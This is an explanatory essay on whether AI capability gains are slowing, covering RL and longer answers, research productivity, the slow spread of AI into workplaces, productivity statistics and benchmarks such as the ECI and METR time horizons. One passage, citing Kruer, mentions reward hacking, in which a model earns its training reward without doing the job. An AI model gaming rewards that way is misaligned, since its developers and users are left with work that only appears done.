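Much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching a model to use longer answers well. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) tries to separate the direct gain from RL from the gain due to longer answers. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord takes to be its base. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and read off its score at the base model's length. The gap between the two models at that length is the direct gain from RL, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

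Scores on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 34 percentage points, with 6 coming directly from reinforcement learning and 28 from answers up to 30 times as long. Longer answers accounted for 82% of that gain, 63% of the gain on graduate-level science questions and 92% of the gain on a mock AIME. A company has to pay for these longer answers every time a customer asks a question, whereas training is a one-time expense.

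This division is a way of accounting for costs. It doesn't show what would have happened without RL, because the base model couldn't have made good use of answers 30 times as long. It is also based on one pair of models.

Epoch AI also argues that the burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

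However, customers who always want the newest capability still pay the launch price. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones score unusually well on them.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) points out that bills also rise because models now take on larger tasks, which need more computation. If an AI agent spends $5 on a job that takes a person an hour and $50 on a job that takes ten hours, its cost per hour of human work is the same. A developer is buying capability with longer answers only when that hourly cost rises. As it approaches a human wage, there is little room to spend more on longer answers and still charge less than a person would.

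### Rewards need checkable answers

RL also needs a reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord says RL training covers only skills that have checkable rewards and that the industry cares enough about to train. Benchmarks mostly test the same skills, so he thinks they are a worse guide to a model's other abilities than they were before reasoning models.

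Kruer (2026) makes the strongest version of this objection in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, written in September 2026 after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kruer calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents, because a theorem is already an exact specification of the task and the proof-checking program Lean can grade an attempt with few loopholes for a model to exploit. In most other work, an expert has to write the specification, and a loose one makes reward hacking more likely, in which a model earns the reward without doing the job.

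Kruer argues that writing exact specifications can cost far more than doing the work itself. Kruer's example is processor design, where a typical project reportedly employs about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. If training tasks outside mathematics and code are that expensive to write, AI developers could run out of good RL tasks long before they run out of chips.

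The best reply is that a developer pays for a training task once and can use it to train many models, so the cost per skill could be low, provided that models can apply what they learn to tasks without a specification. Kruer thinks they can do this only for close variants of the trained tasks. METR saw progress when models designed new AI tests, which is work that no program could grade. This is slight evidence against Kruer's view, but it comes from a single kind of task.

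Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raised a related doubt when OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed the system's procedure, training or failure rate, so the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever combination of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever".

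His complaint about disclosure is fair, but missing information supports neither reading. Choosing between them would require testing the same model on work that Lean can't check. In November, Marcus's *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) focused more on money, arguing that AI may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That argument is about how long investors will pay for AI, and it could hold even if capability keeps rising.

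### Forecasts of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027

Early in 2026, METR revised its estimates of time horizons, which it now found had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. Soon afterwards, a forecaster on an online forum argued from the limits on RL that this growth would slow during 2026 and return to the seven-month rate in 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of the computing budget. Even if growth slowed as predicted, two years at the faster rate would have left time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

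In February, Ord expected the slowdown to be small in 2026 and appreciable only from 2027. He thought the boost to AI progress from extra computation would become about half as important. He also warned that time horizons could keep rising for a while simply because testers and developers spent more on each answer.

By December, METR's tests still showed rapid gains, so the early part of the forum forecast looks wrong. Ord's forecast, which predicts something milder than a plateau, is still unresolved. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, another essay from 2026, gives even odds that AI will transform the world by 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

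Rapid gains in 2026 would be weaker evidence against these forecasts if some companies got the one-time benefit of RL later than others. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in the running notes *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that this was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's frontier roughly doubled its pace only in late 2025. If so, each company would have sped up once, at a different time, and Anthropic's speed-up might owe little to AI doing research.

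Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the break, so this account needs a reason for the delay. The company may have scaled up RL only later, but it hasn't published figures that would show this. A further rise in Anthropic's rate would count against nostalgebraist's explanation, while a return to the earlier rate, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, would support it.

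### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

New methods come from research, and research itself may yield less over time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this across the American economy. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever. Bloom and colleagues found that productivity fell in almost every area they studied, and growth has continued only because the number of researchers kept rising.

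Computer chips are a well-known case of diminishing returns to research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years, while for crop yields it fell by about 5% a year. Across the whole economy since the 1930s, research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

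These numbers depend on treating exponential growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, observes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and argues that it is hardly surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million took more people than going from one to two. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question for judging AI progress, because the trend in dispute is exponential.

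The 6.8% figure for chips doesn't apply directly to AI. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because rapidly growing research effort used up the easier ideas. AI research has expanded even faster, so its productivity could fall more quickly. The main counterargument is that AI systems can now do some of the research, which they could not do in the period the data cover.

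Suppose research gets 20% less productive each year while a laboratory's staff and chips stay the same. AI would have to raise the laboratory's effective research effort by 25% a year to hold the pace of progress steady. If AI raised effort by 30%, progress would speed up by 4% a year. If AI raised effort by 10%, progress would slow by 12% a year and nearly halve in five years. The outcome therefore depends on small differences in two numbers that are poorly measured.

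Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated research could overcome diminishing returns, because better AI would do better research and produce still better AI. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still offset part of the decline in research productivity, while additional people and chips offset the rest.

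The case for automated research also depends on AI speeding up the slowest part of the work. OpenAI's data cast some doubt on this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. The forum user Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that, in the same data, researchers' use of AI agents had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

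This could be due to a shortage of chips for experiments, which Tadepalli's formula allows for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures of activity. But a count of experiments doesn't show how good they are, and AI may help researchers choose better ones. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. Grendel1209 finds that hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, since the two companies have models of similar quality.

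### The marks these causes would leave

If RL and long reasoning stopped producing gains, pretraining loss would keep falling, but scores would stop rising on tests where models could still improve. This comparison works only between models with similar training after pretraining, so it can't be made between GPT-4.5 and o1. If pretraining stopped producing gains, loss would stay flat while scores rose, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. That pattern points to a plateau only if the gains from RL are also shrinking.

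If a developer's gains came only from longer answers, its new models would score better at the highest setting but no better at a fixed answer length. The cost of each hour of human work replaced would also rise with every new model. A rising total bill would not be proof, since it could come from larger tasks.

A shortage of checkable rewards would confine gains to mathematics, code and similar work. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration hints at this, because it tests models in a setting that recent RL has not focused on. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. A gap between subjects could also reflect what developers chose to work on first. It would point to a real limit if it persisted after they had spent heavily on RL in other fields.

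If research productivity were falling, labs would need more staff, more experiments and more AI labour to achieve the same yearly gain in capability. If the use of AI agents soared while the number of experiments stayed flat, that would instead suggest a shortage of computing power for research. In either case, the inputs should be compared with capability gains several months later, because today's experiments contribute to models that don't exist yet.

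## How productivity can keep rising after capability stalls

Even if no developer ever built a better model, workers' output per hour could keep rising for years, because firms take a long time to get the full benefit of a technology they can already buy. Economists call the spread of a technology through workplaces diffusion. Because diffusion is slow, productivity could boom during an AI plateau or slump during rapid progress.

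### Why the gains arrive late

Suppose an insurer's claims staff spend a fifth of their time writing letters. An AI tool halves that time, so each person gains a tenth of the working week. But the insurer doesn't settle any more claims, because every letter still waits two days for a supervisor's signature. To turn the saved time into output, the insurer has to let staff send routine letters themselves, connect the model to its claims database, teach people to spot the model's mistakes and give them more claims to handle. None of this requires a better model, but it could easily take years.

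American factories took decades to switch to electric power. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used their experience to explain why computers had brought so little measured productivity growth. Electric motors first drove factory machines in the early 1880s, but by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine (1983) calculated that their share reached about 78% in 1929.

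In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept most of this layout. They used each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines, so the machines still had to stand near the shaft.

The larger gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through the plant. They could build on a single floor with lighter walls, since the walls no longer had to support the shafts, and alter one department without stopping the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that owners had been slow to switch because it didn't pay to scrap a steam plant that still worked. Cheaper electricity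 after about 1914 and the investment boom of the 1920s made switching worthwhile.

The results then came quickly. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, had grown less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few unusual inventions can't explain it.

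Factory records support the claim about redesign. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) followed 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by 10% relative to mills that did not, and extra machinery and power explained little of the gain. Fully electrified mills were also more productive than mills that combined electricity with steam or water, but this comparison is only suggestive because their owners may have been better managers anyway. In other industries, factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or if a corporation owned them, though the corporations' advantage mostly reflected their larger capital.

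Power stations became more efficient and electricity became cheaper while factories were adopting it, so electrification is an imperfect example of a technology that has stopped improving. Wages also rose steeply after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave factory owners another reason to reorganise. Earlier studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s to electricity. This history shows that large gains can arrive decades after an invention, but not how large they would have been without further improvements.

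AI could spread faster than electricity did, since an office can start using a new model without rewiring the building. But changing who approves a claim, or who is responsible for a mistake, may take as long as it always has.

### Why measured productivity can dip first

Official figures can make a firm look less productive while it reorganises. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes this to investments that national accounts mostly miss, such as training and new ways of working.

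A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and sells $10 million of services a year. In the first year of an AI project, it takes ten of them off their normal work to redesign its procedures and train the others. Sales fall to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new procedures are worth the $1 million in lost sales, the firm has produced as much as before, but statisticians don't count the procedures as output.

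The next year all 100 employees return to normal work, and the better procedures lift sales to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, although the real improvement is 10%. Statisticians also leave the procedures out of the firm's capital, so they attribute the whole gain to greater efficiency when part of it is a return on the previous year's investment. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then climbs in a J shape.

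Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate how much of this investment goes unrecorded. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they infer that it has also built valuable assets that don't appear in its accounts. After adjusting for assets related to software and computer hardware, they estimated that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The effects of AI were still small then.

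This method would work badly in a bubble, because if investors overvalue companies that buy AI, it will record hidden assets that do not exist. A dip in productivity also does not show that a boom is coming, because a company that spent money on a useless tool would have the same disappointing figures in the first year.

### A burst of growth from a frozen model

The following hypothetical calculation shows what diffusion alone could do. Capability freezes in year 0, and nobody releases a better model afterwards. The share of workers using AI follows an S-curve that levels off at 80%:

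*A* = 0.8 / (1 + *e*^(−0.8(*t* − 4)))

Here *t* is the number of years since the freeze. Adoption is fastest at the midpoint, year 4, when 16% of all workers start using AI within a year. Each user produces 5% more per hour, so AI adds 16% × 5%, or 0.8 percentage points, to annual productivity growth at the peak.

The last column of the table adds the J-curve, on the assumption that the firm uses up the equivalent of a tenth of each new user's annual output on training and redesign when it brings that person in, and that this work isn't counted as output.

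| Year | Workers using AI | Productivity gain | Growth added, points a year | Measured gain with set-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.12 | −0.1% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.7% | 0.45 | −0.2% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 67% | 3.3% | 0.45 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 77% | 3.8% | 0.12 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 79% | 4.0% | 0.026 | 3.9% |

The AI model stays the same throughout, but its contribution to productivity growth rises until year 4 and then declines, falling below 0.03 points a year by year 10. An economist who used productivity growth to judge the technology would think that AI had improved faster and faster until year 4 and then stalled.

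With set-up costs, measured productivity stays below its starting level for more than three years, so anyone who looked only at the first three years would have judged the technology a failure. Measured productivity growth then peaks at about 1.1 points a year around year 5, well above the true maximum of 0.8.

After the burst ends, workers still produce about 4% more per hour than they would without AI, but that gain stops growing. If firms gradually learned to get 10% from each user instead of 5%, the eventual gain would be 8% with the same model. This second burst would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a better model.

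### Experiments with workers

The best evidence on what AI does for workers comes from studies that compare similar people with and without it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers more than 5,000 customer-support staff at a company where some received an AI assistant months before others. The study compared those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during chats. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average. New and less skilled staff gained much more, while the most experienced gained little.

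In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher.

Both studies used models that were far behind the frontier by 2026. A call centre that has never used AI could presumably still get a similar gain from a model that old. The results don't apply directly to a whole job, though. If writing takes up a tenth of the week, doing it in 40% less time frees only 4% of the week.

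The evidence for skilled programmers is more mixed. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates.

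The trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not measure exactly how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable.

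The models improved in 2025, but the developers also had more practice with AI, used different tools and chose different tasks. All of these could have contributed to the change from 19% slower to 18% faster, and a trial that compares AI with no AI can't separate their effects.

### Company surveys and national statistics

Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of the firms used AI, but as of early 2026 more than 80% reported that it had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

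Workers are more enthusiastic. In a PwC survey of almost 50,000 people, reported by the technology newsletter Platformer, 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers. Both surveys can be right, since daily users may be a small part of a firm's staff, and the time an individual saves doesn't always become extra output. But people who find AI useful are also more likely to use it daily, and most people are poor judges of how their productivity compares with their colleagues'.

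American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6%, as reported on November 5 in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, Mutikani (2026) linked the change to a large upward revision of gross domestic product. Mutikani added that economists and policymakers still *expect* AI spending to bring significant productivity gains.

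A single quarter's productivity growth is a poor guide because revisions can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the quarterly figure by 1.3 points at an annual rate, which is more than AI's entire contribution at the peak of the frozen-model example. It revised growth over the year to the third quarter by less, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

Productivity growth over longer periods is less noisy but harder to connect with AI. Since the end of 2019, American productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. The 0.8-point difference happens to match the peak in the example, but the current cycle began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared and includes a pandemic that changed who worked and how. Recent growth is also close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year.

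Even a precise estimate of AI's contribution would leave open whether the gains came from newer models or from wider use of old ones.

### How much existing models could still add

Some economists have tried to estimate how much AI could raise productivity even if it stopped improving. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, based on 100,000 conversations with its Claude models. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the company concluded that AI cut the time by about 80%. If adoption across the whole economy took ten years, this implied that existing models could raise annual American productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points.

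Over a decade that comes to about 20%. It would roughly double the recent growth rate, and the boost would then fade, as in the frozen-model example. But the time estimates came from a model, and the calculation left out the time people spent checking or correcting answers after a conversation ended. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Each of these probably makes the figure too high.

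Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, arrived at a far smaller number, a rise in total factor productivity of no more than 0.66% over ten years, mainly because he expected firms to find AI profitable in only about 5% of the economy's tasks within that time. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take part in, and little of it from the slight difference in what they measure. How much work AI takes part in depends on firms as well as on models.

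Even a quarter of Anthropic's estimate would add almost half a percentage point to annual growth for a decade. Productivity could therefore keep rising long after capability plateaus, though the size of the rise is very uncertain.

### Code, revenue and reported speedups

Because national statistics are slow and noisy, people who follow AI closely often use quicker indicators. These indicators have the same weakness, and some have additional ones.

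Code is easy to count, but the count can overstate productivity gains because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. In METR's first trial, developers' completed work contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor of 1.8, a value within that range, would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If half the remaining code were of little use, such as code for a dashboard that nobody would have written by hand, the increase in useful code would be about 2.2-fold.

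Coding is also only part of a researcher's work. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else, so that it is proportional to the square root of each. Then 2.2 times as much useful code multiplies output by √2.2, or about 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the true increase could be much larger, but eight times as much code could mean only 50% more research. The amount of code could also keep rising with an unchanged model if employees ran more agents at once.

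Revenue is a better measure. Todd calls it a favourite benchmark in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because it is hard to game, since companies that pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful from it. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026.

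A change in market share can produce the same apparent acceleration. Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd thinks this describes much of what happened as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

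Revenue also depends on how many people use AI and what they pay. In the frozen-model example, if a developer charged every user the same fee, its revenue would rise 25-fold in ten years without any improvement to its product. A price war could cut revenue even while the models got better.

Self-reported speedups are the least reliable of these indicators. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

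The speedup a worker reports from AI can be much larger than the increase in the value of their work. For example, an analyst might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on core analysis, where AI makes no difference, and 10 hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the analyst reports a threefold speedup. But without AI, the analyst would have skipped the charts and done 40 hours of core analysis. If the charts are worth as much as 20 hours of analysis, the week's work is worth 50 hours of analysis instead of 40, a gain of 25%.

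The reported value may also be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

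AI companies' surveys of their own employees have similar problems. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold productivity gain from one model in February 2026 and an average fourfold gain from its successor, Mythos. Greenblatt estimated the true gain from Mythos at about 1.6-fold. METR thought another Anthropic survey, of how staff used its models, provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

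Another reason rising self-reports are weak evidence about capability is that they can also reflect practice and new tools. In METR's survey, the median respondent remembered a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and reported a twofold gain for March 2026. By then respondents had better models, but they also had another year of practice, and half of them regularly used Claude Code, an AI coding agent released only about a year earlier.

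### Which conclusions about capability fail

Even a long productivity boom doesn't rule out a plateau in AI capabilities, since firms could still be catching up with models released years earlier. American factories, for example, were still gaining from the electric motor more than 40 years after they first used it.

Weak productivity growth is also poor evidence for a plateau. Few workers may be using the new models, or firms may be spending time on training and redesign that the statistics don't capture. A productivity boom can also end without a plateau, because growth fades once most people who can use a technology have adopted it, even if developers have far better models that firms haven't yet learned to use.

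Trends in capability are also an unreliable guide to near-term economic effects. A government convinced that capability had stalled could not conclude that jobs and workplaces would soon stop changing. An investor who correctly predicted better models could still lose money if customers took ten years to reorganise around them.

A narrower productivity study could provide evidence about capability. An employer could take workers who already know how to use AI and randomly assign each of their tasks to last year's model or this year's, with the same software and time limits. If the newer model saved more time without lowering quality, released models would have become more capable at that work. If it saved no more time, the models might have stopped improving, or the workers might already be spending most of their time on checking and meetings that a better model can't shorten. The employer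 would need to test the two models without the workers to find out which.

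## Choosing a measure of capability

Testing models directly removes the influence of firms and their habits, but the choice of measure can still determine whether progress appears to have slowed. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models almost stopped improving on one well-known test while their scores on another rose sharply.

### Tests that run out of room

Scores have leveled off on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing, and that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. That left little room for improvement, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. The table compares MMLU scores with Epoch AI's figures for the same models on a mock version of the AIME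 mathematics competition.

| Model | Release | MMLU | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 90.2% | 38% |

The gains on MMLU shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5, while those on the mock AIME grew from 5 points to 32. The MMLU gains look like a slowdown in raw points, but not when measured against the 93% ceiling. GPT-4 was 6.6 points below that ceiling, GPT-4o was 4.3 below and GPT-4.1 was 2.8 below, so each new model removed about a third of the remaining avoidable errors.

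A test can also be too hard to show progress. In 2023 the mock AIME would have been a poor guide, because GPT-4 scored 1% and nearly every other model scored about the same. At the other extreme, Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. Knowing the highest possible score and how far below it the leading models are helps in judging whether flat scores indicate a plateau.

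### Ratings by users

Preference ratings have no maximum score. A website shows a user two answers from unnamed models, the user picks the better one, and the site turns many such votes into ratings with a formula from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' ratings, known as Elo scores. If A leads by 100 points, it wins about 64% of the time, whether both models are good or bad.

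These ratings can still flatten while the models improve, because a vote records only the differences that a user notices. In a hypothetical example, users notice a difference between one model and a second, newer one in 60% of comparisons, and always prefer the newer one when they do. They call the rest ties, which count as half a win. The second model's win rate is then 80%, which gives it a lead of 241 points. A third model improves just as much, but mainly on problems that few users ask about or could judge. If users notice a difference in only 10% of comparisons, its win rate over the second is 55% and its lead is 35 points.

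Anyone who watched the ratings would think progress had fallen by 85%. Someone who asks for a birthday poem can't see that the model has learned to find a subtle error in a proof. Harder questions and expert voters would reveal some of the difference between models, but the rating would then no longer measure what ordinary users prefer.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

When a test saturates, researchers usually write a harder one. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, according to Lee. But scores on the two exams can't be compared directly. Ho and colleagues designed the method behind the ECI to put such tests on one scale.

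The method starts from a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above scores 88% and four units above scores 98%. Scores therefore flatten as they approach 100%, and a small rise in score near the top of a test can reflect as much gain in capability as a large rise in the middle.

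The next step is to use models that took two tests to put both tests on the same scale. In an invented example, model A scores 27% on an easy test and model B scores 88%. On a hard test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%. A and C have no test in common, but each can be compared with B. If both slopes are 1, A is one unit below the easy test's difficulty and B is two units above it, so B is three units stronger than A. B is also two units below the hard test's difficulty and C is level with it, so C is two units stronger than B and five units stronger than A.

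The capability estimates depend heavily on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, B would be only one unit below it, and C's lead over B would halve. Estimating slopes takes many models, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these would add little information about how the benchmarks compare.

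The last step is to choose a zero and a unit. Only the difference between *C* and *D* enters the formula, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty does not affect the formula's result. Ho and colleagues gave an old benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

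A point on the ECI is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, not a percentage, and the gain on a given test that goes with each point varies along the scale. Between GPT-4o at 129 and GPT-4.5 at 136, the mock AIME score rose by about four percentage points per ECI point. Between o3 at 144 and GPT-5 at 150, it rose by only about one percentage point per ECI point, while the FrontierMath score rose by about three.

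### How the time horizon works

METR measures AI capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in the time they take people, a unit anyone can picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster. METR timed professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

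Each model then tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit uses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

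Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 attempts at 15-minute tasks, 5 of 10 at one-hour tasks and 2 of 10 at four-hour tasks. A 50% horizon of one hour with *β* = 1 fits all three results exactly, and the same curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actual horizons were almost the same, at 59 and 15 minutes.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

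### When models outrun the longest tasks

A time horizon becomes erratic, rather than flat, when the test saturates. If a model passes 90% of attempts at eight-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer, a curve with *β* = 1 puts its horizon at 72 hours, while one with *β* = 2 puts it at 24. We can't tell from the long tasks which curve is right, so the estimate depends heavily on how often the model fails at short ones.

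Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its horizon to nine hours, because the better record on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, according to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Near that limit, chance alone could make steady progress look like a sudden jump or a stall.

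Longer tasks are expensive to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. METR's November update still added much longer tasks. It put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). However, the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. METR's earlier analysis suggested that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that the lengths of the longest tasks in a suite are likely to be overestimated.

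### Objections to METR's tasks

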